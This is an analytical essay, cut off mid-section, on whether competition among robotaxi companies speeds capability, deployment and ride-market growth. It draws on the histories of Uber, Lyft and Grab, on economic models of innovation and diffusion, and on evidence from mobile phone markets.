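# Whether competition among self-driving companies speeds up deployment and market growth, and what ride-hailing shows

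## The question, the companies and the terms

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. In late 2026, people in San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and a dozen or so other US cities can order one on their phones, much as they would an Uber. Several companies sell these rides and more are preparing to. People who follow the industry disagree about whether having more companies helps it grow. Some think competition improves the technology and expands the market faster. Others think a few large companies would do both sooner and with less waste. A third group wants rival fleets to take bookings through shared apps.

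Ride-hailing with human drivers is the obvious place to look for evidence, because it has a longer commercial history than robotaxis. Uber and Lyft competed in the United States, and Grab and Gojek competed in Southeast Asia, as did Uber until it sold its business there to Grab in 2018. However, a robotaxi company differs from Uber in ways that limit the comparison.

### From drivers to fleets

A ride-hailing app serves riders and drivers. Both want short waits, but riders want low fares and drivers want high ones. The company owns few or none of the cars. It offers each rider's request to a nearby driver, collects the fare and keeps part of it.

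Riders and drivers each make the app more useful to the other. More drivers shorten waits, which attracts riders, and more riders reduce the time drivers spend idle. Economies of density are these gains in waiting time and vehicle use when more riders and cars share one network in one area. Waiting time depends on the number of cars near the rider, so a company's worldwide size does little for someone waiting in Denver. If idle cars sit at random points across a city, the average distance from a rider to the nearest one is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so four times as many idle cars halve the distance. Dividing one fleet evenly between two apps that cannot match riders with each other's cars raises the distance by about 40%, a loss called network splitting.

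Riders and drivers can recover some of what they lose from being split between companies by multi-homing, which means using two or more apps and taking whichever offers the better ride or job. Interoperability goes further by letting a car take requests from several competing networks at once. Consolidation, a fall in the number of independent companies through merger, purchase or exit, also ends the split, but it leaves riders with fewer alternatives. Most US cities have settled at two ride-hailing companies. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Wansley and Smith (2026) call Uber and Lyft a duopoly with limited power over fares, because travellers can still take a taxi or a bus or drive themselves.

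Removing drivers could help a robotaxi service undercut Uber, since they account for an estimated 50–70% of the cost of a traditional ride, according to The Economist's *The trillion-dollar robotaxi race*. But somebody must then buy the cars and pay to fuel, clean, repair and park them, as drivers do in traditional ride-hailing. The service also needs people to run depots and help the cars remotely when they get stuck. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that Waymo, the largest US operator, plans to go from about 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027. Platform Aeronaut, an investor's newsletter, puts Waymo's newest model at roughly $75,000 a car. On that estimate, the extra 16,000 vehicles would cost $1.2 billion, not including depots.

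Owning the vehicles also makes idle time more expensive. A driver waiting for a request costs Uber almost nothing, but a parked robotaxi is capital earning no return. Utilisation, the share of a vehicle's working time spent carrying passengers, therefore matters much more to a fleet owner than to a ride-hailing company that doesn't own its cars. Demand for rides also varies from hour to hour. Human drivers can log on for Friday night and stay at home on Tuesday morning, but a fleet large enough for Friday sits idle on Tuesday, as Platform Aeronaut points out, and a smaller one leaves people waiting on Friday.

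The cars can belong to a company other than the one that built the technology. Waymo pays Avis, Lyft's Flexdrive subsidiary and others to look after cars in some cities, and Uber has started spending its own money on vehicles and depots.

### The driving system and the booking network

A robotaxi service has two layers. The driving system is the software and sensors that drive the car, and it takes years of research spending to develop. The booking network is the app and the riders and vehicles it connects. Waymo builds a driving system and also runs its own app. The British company Wayve develops self-driving software and leaves the rest of the service to other companies. Uber stopped building its own driving system in 2020 and now wants people to book other companies' robotaxis through its app.

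The history of Uber, Lyft, Grab and Gojek is direct evidence about how booking networks compete. These companies spent heavily on discounts and bonuses to attract more riders and drivers than their rivals in a city. We can learn from their history what happens to waiting times, fares and ride numbers when two networks share a city or when one leaves. But they used human drivers and didn't need to develop a driving system, so their history is only indirect evidence about whether competition makes such a system safer or more versatile. That evidence is mainly about incentives, since a company that expects to win riders, or fears losing them, may spend more on research.

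The comparison with ride-hailing is imperfect even for booking networks. A human driver who dislikes one app can switch to another within seconds, but a robotaxi's owner decides which networks can send it requests. An owner with its own app may prefer not to allow other companies' networks.

### Who sells driverless rides

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, operates in 15 US cities (Hong, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026). It gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator counts (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Tesla sells rides with no safety monitor in seven cities in Texas and Florida (IT之家, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*, 2026). Its cars drove 558,000 driverless miles in their best week, while Waymo's averaged 3.90 million a week in the second quarter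 (Lambert, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, 2026). Amazon's Zoox, whose cars have no steering wheel, began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August, when it had about 50 vehicles by Platform Aeronaut's estimate. The Chinese operators Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide are expanding abroad, partly through Uber, which has offered Baidu's driverless cars in Dubai since August. Uber also carries Waymo rides in Austin and Atlanta under an exclusive arrangement due to end by early 2028, and The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* names six other driving-system partners, including Zoox. Lyft works with Waymo in Nashville.

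The size of Tesla's fleet is uncertain. Platform Aeronaut counted about 60 cars in August and cited other estimates from 21 to 104. Waymo's cars each drive about 1,000 miles a week, and at that rate Tesla would have needed more than 500 cars to cover the miles it drove in its best week, in October. It seems much more likely that Tesla's fleet has grown several times over since the summer than that each Tesla drives far more than each Waymo. Tesla announced in December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total includes miles with a human supervisor.

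### Three claims about rivalry

"Competition is good for robotaxis" can mean at least three things:

- Rivalry improves capability, meaning where, how safely and in what conditions a driving system can drive without human help.
- Rivalry speeds deployment, meaning the number of driverless vehicles, cities and paid rides actually in service.
- Rivalry enlarges the whole ride market, counting rides with human drivers as well as without.

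Capability, deployment and market growth can change independently. In 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, a clear step back in capability, but kept adding cars. A company can also fill a city with robotaxis by taking Uber's customers, which greatly increases deployment but barely changes the total number of rides.

The useful measures of capability are crashes per mile, how often a system needs remote help, and the range of roads and weather it can handle. Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and estimates that at least 841 people avoided injuries as a result. Both figures are the company's own. The California filings offer a check outside its marketing, although the company supplies that data too. Hubbard found 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter, counting any contact however minor, and 4.9 remote-assistance stops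 per 1,000 miles.

Paid rides are the best single measure of deployment, supplemented by the number of cities served and vehicles in service. Permits and miles driven are also popular measures, but they can be misleading. Permits can far outnumber the cars in use. In August, Nevada regulators approved about 7,100 robotaxis for the county around Las Vegas, when the entire US fleet was around 4,000. Miles can rise while ridership falls. Waymo drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second but made 3% fewer passenger trips, because 47.9% of its miles had no rider aboard.

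Market size is the hardest of the three to measure, because it requires adding up rides across companies that publish different data and then estimating what each passenger would otherwise have done. Prices complicate it further because riders respond to the effective fare, which is what they pay after discounts and promotions, and an increase in rides during a promotion may not outlast it. One approach is to follow individual riders. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used emailed receipts to track established Uber riders in three markets. Those who took up Waymo made 11% more trips in total, across Uber, Lyft and Waymo, in the first half of 2026 than a year before, while riders who never tried it made fewer. But there were only 268 adopters, and they were unusually heavy users, so perhaps the people who tried Waymo were those whose need for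 rides was growing anyway.

All three claims are also causal. Showing that Waymo grew after Tesla arrived is not enough to establish them, because Waymo might have grown just as fast without Tesla. Better evidence compares places or periods that differ in little besides the number of rivals.

### What "unsaturated" means

A market is unsaturated when most possible customers or trips are not yet served, so a seller can grow without taking a rival's customers. Whether a second company adds rides or mostly divides the existing ones depends on whether the market is unsaturated.

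Waymo has plenty of room to grow nationally. Its rides equal roughly half of one percent of US rides on Uber and Lyft, based on Platform Aeronaut's figures of about 500,000 paid Waymo rides a week in August, or 26 million a year, and about 5 billion a year for Uber and Lyft. California has well over half of Waymo's cars, according to Bloomberg fleet counts relayed by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*. If cars elsewhere were as busy as the Californian ones in September, Waymo would be carrying around 630,000 rides a week, still under 0.7% of the Uber and Lyft total. Platform Aeronaut gives the share as "barely 1%", but the 60–65 million rides behind that figure appear to include other countries. Uber handled 4.1 billion trips worldwide across all its services in the third quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). Waymo's California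 total for the same months was 4.08 million.

Those percentages measure robotaxis against existing ride-hailing, which is a small part of travel. About 92% of American households have a motor vehicle, as Wansley and Smith note, and most of their trips don't involve ride-hailing. Americans spend around $50 billion a year on ride-hailing, while Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has said self-driving technology could be worth $1 trillion or more in America alone. Khosrowshahi has an interest in a high estimate, but the two figures reflect different kinds of growth. Robotaxis could take over every Uber ride in the country without enlarging the ride market. To enlarge it, they have to replace private driving, draw people off buses, or prompt trips that nobody would have made otherwise.

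A national average also hides differences between cities, because a spare car in Phoenix can't serve a rider in Boston. The table lists the fleet counts that Herger relays alongside YipitData's estimates of Waymo's share of ride-hailing spending in June 2026, as reported in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026). The density column divides the number of cars by the service area, and it is only approximate because most of the underlying figures are minimums.

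| City | Waymo cars | Service area (km²) | Cars per 100 km² | Share of ride-hailing spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 | 140 | 15% |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 | 290 | 15% |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 | 56 | 16% |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 | 77 | – |
| Houston | over 50 | 130 | 38 | – |

Waymo provides well under 1% of the country's rides but takes about a seventh of the money spent on rides in its main cities. The exact shares are uncertain. A year earlier, The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) cited YipitData for a 27% share in San Francisco. Waymo's California rides rose 50% in the year to September 2026, so its share is unlikely to have really fallen from 27% to 15%. It is more likely that the area measured changed, and Darth Sahara warns that this area has kept changing as Waymo expands.

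Other figures also suggest local crowding. In Austin, Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in one October week, close to the 406,000 a week that Waymo had averaged there in the spring. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that Uber and Lyft drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. An earlier Gridwise comparison, cited by Platform Aeronaut, found that drivers in robotaxi cities completed 5.3% fewer trips an hour at the end of 2025 than a year before, about twice the 2.6% fall nationwide. That is consistent with robotaxis taking some of their passengers, although cities with robotaxis differ from the rest of the country in other ways.

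Waymo's rollout suggests that the company sees the same limit. The Economist reported that Waymo has put fairly small numbers of cars into several cities, instead of trying to fill one, to keep utilisation high. An operator can expand into other cities only as fast as it can win permits and open depots there. Until it does, a second fleet in Austin competes with the first for riders in that city.

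## The case that rivalry speeds up development and growth

Uber's Dara Khosrowshahi welcomes robotaxi competition. "All of this competition in autonomous is going to create safer streets," he said in August 2025, two months after Tesla began its service in Austin, according to Benzinga. He has also said the market is too large to be winner-takes-all, Wccftech reports. In Mint's *Why Uber Is Investing Heavily In India Despite Losses* (2026), he said of Uber's rivals in India that competition "makes us better". The investment firm Baillie Gifford (2026) agrees, and expects falling costs and better rides to enlarge the market, "creating more opportunity for everyone".

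None of this quite amounts to a claim that a market grows faster because it has several sellers. In The Verge's *Dara Khosrowshahi on replacing Uber drivers — and himself — with AI*, Khosrowshahi credited better AI models, better simulation and the many Waymo engineers now working at other companies for bringing more companies close to driverless operation, but he did not credit competition.

Khosrowshahi also has an obvious business interest in competition among self-driving companies. Uber no longer builds a driving system, and *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* (Singh, 2026) reports that it had more than 30 self-driving partners by November 2026. A company can bargain harder with thirty suppliers than with one, so he would probably welcome competition among them even if it didn't speed up progress. But the case doesn't depend on his word, because economists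 worked out most of the arguments decades before anyone sold a driverless ride.

### Newcomers have less to lose

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why an established company may have less incentive to develop an invention than a newcomer does. Suppose an invention would raise a monopolist's yearly profit from 40 to 100, a gain of 60. An outsider who earns nothing today and would take over the market with the same invention would gain the full 100. If the invention costs the equivalent of 80 a year to develop, only the outsider would find it worth paying for. Economists call this the replacement effect, because part of the monopolist's new profit only replaces the old one.

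Uber is in roughly the monopolist's position, although it has competitors. Its free cash flow passed $10 billion over the twelve months to mid-2026, and driverless cars carried under 0.5% of its trips, according to Platform Aeronaut. When a robotaxi replaces a human driver on an Uber trip, Uber gains only the difference between what it earns on the two. Alphabet had no ride business to protect when it started work on self-driving cars, so any profit from rides would be new. Uber tried to build its own driving system before 2020, but it was losing money then ($8.5 billion in 2019), so it had no profit to replace either.

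Waymo is the established robotaxi company, but unlike the monopolist in Arrow's example, it has little profit to protect for now. The Economist reported in late 2025 that every robotaxi service was losing money, and Alphabet's chief executive doesn't expect Waymo to matter to the parent company's finances until 2027 or 2028. The 40 in Arrow's example is therefore zero or less for Waymo, so it has as much reason as anyone to improve its technology. This would change if Waymo became very profitable in cities where it had no robotaxi rival. A cheaper car or a system that could handle snow would then be worth less to Waymo than to a newcomer, at least where Waymo already served most of the riders. Arrow's argument for keeping the market open therefore gets stronger as the leading company becomes more profitable.

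Indian ride-hailing may be an example of the replacement effect, though in pricing rather than driving technology. Rapido, a younger company that grew through motorbike and three-wheeler rides, charges drivers a subscription instead of taking a commission on their trips. Khosrowshahi told the podcast People by WTF (2025) that this leaves drivers with more than they get from a company like Uber, which was taking a commission on every trip. To copy Rapido, Uber had to give up that commission, while Rapido had much less commission income to lose. Entrepreneur India put Rapido at 4.3 million rides a day, compared with 2–3 million for Uber and its older rival Ola combined. By May 2026 Uber also had a subscription model in India, and Khosrowshahi told Mint that drivers preferred it.

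That looks like a newcomer forcing an established company to adopt a better idea. But Khosrowshahi also pointed out in 2025 that Rapido wasn't making money, and said the real test was how fast a company could grow while profitable. Rapido may have won some of its rides by being willing to lose money on them.

Arrow's example supports letting newcomers in, but it doesn't show that five companies will invent more than two. The outsider gains 100 only if it ends up with the whole market. If two outsiders both succeed and then cut fares until each earns 30, neither gains as much as the monopolist's 60, and neither would have paid 80 to develop the invention. A monopolist that expects an outsider to succeed can also no longer count on keeping its 40, so it may invest to keep the outsider out.

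### The fear of being second

In August 2016 Uber's executives were openly worried about falling behind on self-driving cars. Jeff Holden, then its chief product officer, told Fortune (2016) that the technology would not be evenly distributed and that whoever developed it would have a unique edge. He thought Uber might not need to be first but had to avoid being last.

In 1985, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole modelled two companies that each choose when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. Waiting saves money, but the company that adopts first earns more until the other follows.

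Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A company that launches first in a city in year five would earn a total profit of 100, and one that launches second would earn 40. A company with no rival would wait until year five, the most profitable date. But if a rival is about to launch then, the company does better to launch in year four and earn 90 than to launch second and earn 40. The rival can reason the same way about year three, when launching first would earn 70. This stops in year two, when launching is so expensive that the first company would earn only 40, the same as the second. The city gets its robotaxis three years sooner, and competition has cut the leader's profit from 100 to 40.

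The result depends on how much a company gains from being first. Fudenberg and Tirole also showed that when the gain is small enough, both companies can settle on adopting late, since neither has much reason to adopt first.

The more room a market has for several companies, the less urgent it is for each to launch first, which creates a tension within the case for rivalry. People who want many robotaxi companies tend to say that the market has room for all of them. Eight days after Holden's remarks, Fortune (2016) carried a Reuters survey in which 11 economists said ride-hailing had room for at least two successful companies and perhaps a few smaller ones. Lyft was saying much the same. If they are right, and the same holds for robotaxis, coming second isn't a disaster and the fear of it shouldn't bring launches forward by much. Holden's view implies a frantic race, but also a winner that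 the others may never catch.

Uber's experience so far favours the more relaxed view. It stopped developing its own self-driving cars in 2020 and now offers other companies' robotaxis in several countries, though we don't yet know whether it will earn much from them.

A launch is weak evidence that a company is trying to pre-empt its rivals. Tesla opened in Austin in June 2025 with just over ten cars, for an invited group of influencers and early adopters. This could reflect a fear of falling further behind Waymo, but a small launch is also a sensible way to test a new service, and it pleases shareholders. Platform Aeronaut estimates that Tesla's paid miles fell from about 500,000 in April 2026 to about 200,000 a month in May and June, while the company prepared to switch to its purpose-built Cybercab. Growth resumed by the autumn, but the early launch had led to very little deployment in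 its first year.

Regulators can also make companies hurry. The robotaxi permits that Nevada granted in August lapse if a company hasn't started commercial service within 120 days, so each holder would have a reason to launch by mid-December even if it had no rivals.

Hurrying can also backfire, because an earlier launch is a gain only if the driving system is ready. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that was competing with Waymo in San Francisco, was involved in a serious accident. Cruise was not fully open with federal investigators afterward, and General Motors later closed the service. Nobody can say how much competitive pressure contributed to these events.

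### Several methods at once

In 2016 nobody knew which method of building a driving system would work, and to some extent nobody knows now. Trying several methods at once makes it more likely that at least one succeeds. If each has a 30% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 76%.

Robotaxi companies have made different technical and business choices. The Economist counted 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light) on Waymo's newest cars, while Tesla uses only eight cameras. Waymo's extra sensors give it more ways to detect a pedestrian in the dark. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, is betting that cameras and good software will be enough and will make his cars cheaper. Analysts cited by Platform Aeronaut expect parts for a Tesla robotaxi to cost $25,000–30,000 in the long run, compared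 with $65,000–100,000 for Waymo's current generation. Zoox designed its vehicle from scratch, and Wayve is selling its software to carmakers.

The case for some of these bets has already changed. American-made lidars that used to cost $100,000 now sell for little more than $1,000, so leaving them out saves much less than it once did. Tesla also expected data from millions of customers' cars to give it a large head start, but Musk has since said that the company needs driving data specific to the Cybercab before it can expand. If Tesla's had been the only serious programme, Americans would have had very few driverless rides while it worked this out. But Waymo was already carrying hundreds of thousands of passengers a week with a different method.

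Separate companies with separate investors can keep pursuing different approaches for a decade, as Waymo and Tesla have. A rich company such as Alphabet could afford to run several programmes itself, but a manager would have to choose between them, usually before the results were clear, and one who believed in cameras would close the lidar team.

Rivalry also helps because companies learn from each other. The Waymo engineers whom Khosrowshahi mentioned took what they knew to their new employers. This spreads good ideas and saves each company from repeating the same mistakes, but it makes the bets less independent than assumed in the 76% figure. It also reduces what the original inventor can earn, so a leading company that expects its staff to leave may spend a bit less on research.

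### Independent systems as a safety benefit

In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Wansley and Smith argue that having several developers could also improve safety. If companies develop their driving systems independently, somebody could eventually combine two of them in one vehicle, and the pair could be safer than anything a single company would build.

Suppose two systems each miss a certain kind of hazard once in every 10,000 encounters, and the car brakes if either one notices it. If their failures are independent, both miss the hazard once in 100 million encounters. But some hazards are hard to see, so when one system misses a hazard, the other may be more likely to miss it too. If the second system fails in one in ten of those cases, both fail once in 100,000 encounters, which is ten times better than a single system but a thousand times worse than if the failures were independent.

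The second figure is probably more accurate. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether different versions of an ordinary program fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 versions separately, then ran a million tests on each. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult. Robotaxi developers hire from one another and many use Nvidia's chips, so we should expect them to share some weaknesses. But Waymo and Tesla use different sensors, and heavy rain or low sun affects lidar and cameras differently.

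Combining the systems also poses practical problems. A car that brakes whenever either system detects a hazard will also brake for roughly twice as many false alarms, and sudden stops can cause collisions. The two companies would have to cooperate, and neither Waymo nor Tesla shares its technology. Competition would create the separate systems, but it might take a regulator or a large customer, such as a carmaker, to put them together. Wansley and Smith suggest that the systems could eventually be combined, which seems suitably cautious.

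Having more than one company also helps keep robotaxis available when one company's software fails, even if the companies don't cooperate. A software fault can affect a company's whole fleet. If that company runs every robotaxi in a city, a recall or suspension takes them all off the road. If another company runs a fleet on an unrelated system, passengers can switch to it while engineers fix the fault. This protects deployment more than capability, but it may also help safety indirectly, since a regulator will find it easier to suspend a dangerous fleet when the city doesn't depend on it.

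### Drawing in new riders

Proponents also argue that rivalry grows the market, because a second company attracts people who would otherwise not have tried a robotaxi, or any hired ride.

The standard way to describe how a new product spreads comes from Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, who published it in 1969:

new adopters this year = (p + q × N / m) × (m − N)

Here m is the number of people who will ever adopt the product, N is the number who already have, and m − N is the number who have yet to. p is the chance that one of these remaining people adopts in a given year without influence from earlier adopters, for instance after seeing an advertisement. q measures how strongly earlier adopters influence the rest. Adoption is slow at first, speeds up as N grows, and slows again as the remaining customers run out.

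Rivalry could raise any of the three terms:

- Two companies advertising and opening new areas might raise p.
- More robotaxis on the street, and more friends who have ridden in one, might raise q.
- Lower fares, larger service areas or a wider choice of vehicles might raise m, because more people would find a robotaxi worth using at all.

In 1990, Fareena Sultan, John Farley and Donald Lehmann found that p averaged 0.03 and q averaged 0.38 across 213 applications of such models. To show how much each term matters, the table starts from these averages and gives the result after five years if one term rises by half and the others stay the same.

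| Change | Adopters after five years, as a share of the original m |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| p rises by half | 44% |
| q rises by half | 49% |
| m rises by half | 50% |

A higher p or q brings adoption forward but doesn't change how many people eventually adopt the product, so the advantage fades as the market fills up. A higher m permanently raises that number. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi About Aggregation and Autonomy*, Khosrowshahi said Uber wants to lower prices over a long period because that increases the total market available to it. If competition does permanently lower robotaxi fares, the resulting increase in m is probably its most important effect on growth.

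There is some reason to think q is large for robotaxis. Three-quarters of Americans told the pollster YouGov in 2025 that they had little or no trust in self-driving taxis. The Economist also cites a J.D. Power poll in which people who had tried a robotaxi were more confident than those who hadn't, by 56 percentage points. Some of that gap must exist because trusting people are more willing to ride. But if even half of it comes from the ride itself, every new passenger helps promote robotaxis, and some of the benefit goes to the company's rivals. Conversely, a passenger who reads about one company's crash may avoid all robotaxis, so a careless rival could lower q for everyone.

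Bass's equation counts people who try the product, not how often they use it, and it doesn't show whose customers a new company takes. If a new company wins 100 customers at random from all the people who might use a robotaxi, and 1% of those people already use another company's, about 1 of the 100 comes from a rival and 99 are new to robotaxis. If 60% already do, about 60 come from a rival and 40 are new. On this reasoning, companies in a young market compete mostly with people's existing habits.

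This argument depends heavily on the draw being random, but new companies don't choose cities at random. Tesla launched in Austin, where Waymo was already operating, and the people most likely to try a Tesla live in the service area, have the money and like new technology. Many of them will have used Waymo. Waymo has about 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco, so a random draw weighted by that spending would take 15 of the 100 from Waymo, and the true number would probably be higher.

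The 99 newcomers may also be new only to robotaxis. If 80 of them previously took Ubers with human drivers, the whole ride market has gained at most 19 customers. The calculation supports the claim about deployment much better than the claim about market growth.

Sherwood News quotes Khosrowshahi as saying that total trip growth, with and without drivers, had "significantly accelerated" in Austin and Atlanta, where robotaxis have arrived, thanks to new riders and to existing ones travelling more. In San Francisco, Lyft's rides within Waymo's service area grew about 20% in a year, its strongest growth in any market, according to Platform Aeronaut. These figures are evidence that robotaxis don't simply take trips from Uber and Lyft. They are weaker evidence about the effect of rivalry, because they compare cities before and after robotaxis arrived, not cities with one robotaxi company and cities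 with two.

### What happened with mobile phones

Researchers have been able to compare mobile phone markets that had one seller with those that had several, because governments decided how many companies could run a network and when each could start, and these decisions varied by country. Britain had two competing networks from 1985, when most of Western Europe had one.

Harald Gruber and Frank Verboven used these differences in a 2001 study of the 15 countries then in the European Union. They fitted an S-shaped growth curve, like the one Bass's equation produces, to the share of people with a mobile subscription in each country. They asked whether the curve rose faster once a country had competing operators, and whether it rose faster after the switch from analogue to digital networks, which could carry many more calls on the same radio frequencies.

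Competition sped up the spread of mobile phones in both the analogue and digital periods, but the move to digital, which brought extra capacity, had a larger effect.

Small changes in the speed of such a curve can considerably change how long adoption takes. Suppose, with numbers that aren't from the study, that the ratio of subscribers to people who have yet to subscribe grows at a rate of 0.5 a year. Going from 1% to 50% of the eventual market then takes 9.2 years. At a rate of 0.6, it takes 7.7 years.

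Later studies mostly support this. Petri Rouvinen found in a 2006 study that competition between operators helped digital phones spread in both rich and poor countries, but competition between incompatible technical standards slowed their spread. Yan Li and Bruce Lyons reported in 2012 that the speed of uptake depended on both the number of networks and the history of the market. Phone use could therefore have grown at different rates in two countries that have the same number of operators today, if those operators arrived at different times.

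This is the best evidence that rivalry enlarges an unsaturated market, and it is fairly good. Governments controlled entry, so a new operator's arrival was less likely than in an open market to be just a response to fast growth, although a government might well issue a licence because demand was booming. The main weakness is the analogy between phones and robotaxis. People on different phone networks can call each other, so dividing customers between two companies does little harm to either group, but a rider on one robotaxi app can't summon the nearest car if it is on another. Competition among robotaxi companies could therefore bring the same benefits in price and effort as it did for phones and still do less for growth, because it splits the network.

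Rouvinen's result on standards matters less for robotaxis than it may seem to. Phone customers had to worry about which standard their handset used, but a robotaxi passenger doesn't need to know whether the car has a lidar, so the parallel bets described above shouldn't confuse anyone. Incompatible booking apps are a closer equivalent to incompatible phone standards.

### When cars are the limit

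Gruber and Verboven's finding about capacity suggests that the main limit on the case for rivalry is the supply of cars. If there aren't enough, persuading more people to want a ride doesn't produce more rides.

If a city has 300 robotaxis that can each make 20 trips a day, they can provide 6,000 trips a day. If competition for attention raises demand from 7,000 requests a day to 9,000, passengers still get 6,000 trips, with longer waits or higher fares. Uber faced a similar limit after the pandemic, when drivers were scarce for two or three years. Khosrowshahi told Stratechery that the company spent all of its incentive money on attracting drivers during that period, since discounts for riders would only have lengthened the queue.

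Platform Aeronaut argues that Waymo has been in a similar position. It has raised more than $27 billion since 2020, so a shortage of vehicles and depots, not money, was holding it back. If so, a competitor's advertising could have raised p and q a lot without adding many Waymo rides.

But a competitor can also bring its own cars. If a second company adds 100 robotaxis to the city above, passengers get up to 2,000 more trips a day, whether or not its arrival affects demand. Tesla says it has the factory capacity to make more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, none of which Waymo could have used. The benefit here comes from the second company's production capacity. It shrinks if both companies need the same scarce depot sites or parts, because adding a car at one company may then prevent the other from adding one.

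Similarly, a city that allowed 1,000 robotaxis in total would get no more of them by dividing the permits among four companies. Nevada instead set a separate limit for each company in the Las Vegas area. It allowed Tesla 5,000 cars and Waymo and an Uber subsidiary 1,000 each, and Zoox already had permission for 100. Those limits are far above the number of cars available, so permits don't limit rides there.

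Nearly half of the miles that Waymo's cars drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 were empty. Some of those miles were unavoidable trips to collect the next rider, but Waymo still seems to have had spare cars there for at least part of the day. A rival that made robotaxis more popular in California could have helped fill them, unless it took the passengers for itself.

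## The case for fewer, larger companies

The most powerful advocate of fewer ride-hailing companies was probably SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that owned shares in most of the big ones. It became Uber's largest shareholder in January 2018, with a 15% stake, and already had stakes in Didi in China, Ola in India, Grab in Southeast Asia and 99 in Brazil, according to Quartz's *SoftBank, not Uber, is the real king of ride-hailing* (2018). Rajeev Misra, who ran SoftBank's $100 billion Vision Fund, wanted Uber to concentrate on the United States, Europe, Latin America and Australia. In March 2018, Uber sold its Southeast Asian business to Grab for 27.5% of the combined company.

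The case for fewer companies draws on two costs. SoftBank was worried that ride-hailing networks were spending heavily to win the same riders. When Ford, Volkswagen and General Motors gave up on robotaxis, their problem was the cost of developing a driving system.

### Discounts that cancel out

Ride-hailing companies were losing billions of dollars a year fighting over territory, according to *Uber exits SE Asia in new retreat from global markets* (Reeves, 2018). Uber alone lost $4.5 billion in 2017, up from $2.8 billion the year before.

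A company can spend this much and gain little. Suppose two apps in a city each sell 500,000 rides a month at $10 and keep $2 per ride after paying the driver. One cuts its fare by $3 to win riders from the other, which matches the cut, and the lower fares raise the total from 1 million rides to 1.2 million. Together, the apps go from earning $2 million a month to losing $1.2 million. That is a drop of $3.2 million, or $16 for each of the 200,000 extra rides. Neither app has gained market share, and most of the extra rides will disappear when the discounts end unless the new riders have formed a habit.

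Most of that money benefits riders, since people who would have travelled anyway save $3 a trip. Discounts slow growth only if the companies would otherwise have spent the money on something that lasts longer, such as opening in more cities. SoftBank and Uber both argued roughly this. Quartz reports that Misra insisted Uber should leave unprofitable countries, partly because its growth prospects were better elsewhere. *Uber Is Giving Up on Southeast Asia* (Meyer, 2018) quotes Khosrowshahi telling Uber's staff that the company risked fighting "too many battles across too many fronts and with too many competitors". Selling to Grab would let Uber put more effort into the markets it kept. But these also included large markets with strong rivals. The Irish Times' *SoftBank is now Uber’s largest shareholder as deal closes* pointed out that leaving Asia could bring profits sooner but would give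 up some of the world's biggest transport markets.

SoftBank had a conflict of interest. Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank Grabs a ticket to ride, and Uber’s stranded* (2018), an opinion column published shortly before the sale, questioned the motives of a shareholder that advised Uber to surrender markets to rivals it also owned. SoftBank had also helped fund the fight. The four Grab funding rounds it joined between 2014 and 2017 raised $3.85 billion, by Quartz's figures. An investor with shares in both companies pays for both sides' discounts and has less reason to care which side wins. SoftBank was therefore well placed to judge that the contest was bad for shareholders, but much less so to judge whether a merger would be good for riders. *The Uber-Grab merger and the potentially anti-competitive consequences of the battle* (2020) treats common ownership as a competition problem in its own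 right, and notes that India's competition authority investigated SoftBank's overlapping interests in Uber and Ola.

It isn't clear how hard SoftBank pushed for this deal. Meyer reports that Grab's president said the two companies had thought of it themselves and that SoftBank was "highly supportive". Khosrowshahi denied that consolidation was now Uber's strategy, and Firstpost's *Uber CEO says there are no plans to consolidate its operations* (2018) reported that he planned no more such sales.

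Uber lost the competition in Southeast Asia but still made money there. It had invested $700 million and, according to Khosrowshahi, ended up with a stake worth several billion. If companies expect their rivals to buy them out on such terms, they have more reason to start a subsidy contest, so permissive merger policy could increase the waste that mergers are supposed to end.

### The distance to the nearest car

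Economies of density give a better reason for having fewer booking networks. Suppose a city has n idle cars per square kilometre, at random points. The chance that there is no idle car within r kilometres of a rider is e^(−πnr²). Integrating this over all values of r gives the average distance to the nearest one:

average distance in kilometres = 1 / (2√n)

Splitting idle cars between two companies adds the most distance to the nearest available car in early markets, where cars are sparse. With 16 idle cars per square kilometre, the nearest is 125 metres away on average. If two companies have 8 each and a rider can use only one of them, the average rises to 177 metres. With one idle car per square kilometre, the same split raises it from 500 metres to 707. The proportional increase is the same, but it adds 52 metres in the dense city and 207 metres in the sparse one.

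Waymo's fleets are at the sparse end of this range. The table compares one network with two networks half its size, using Bloomberg's fleet counts for four cities and assuming that a quarter of the cars are idle at any moment.

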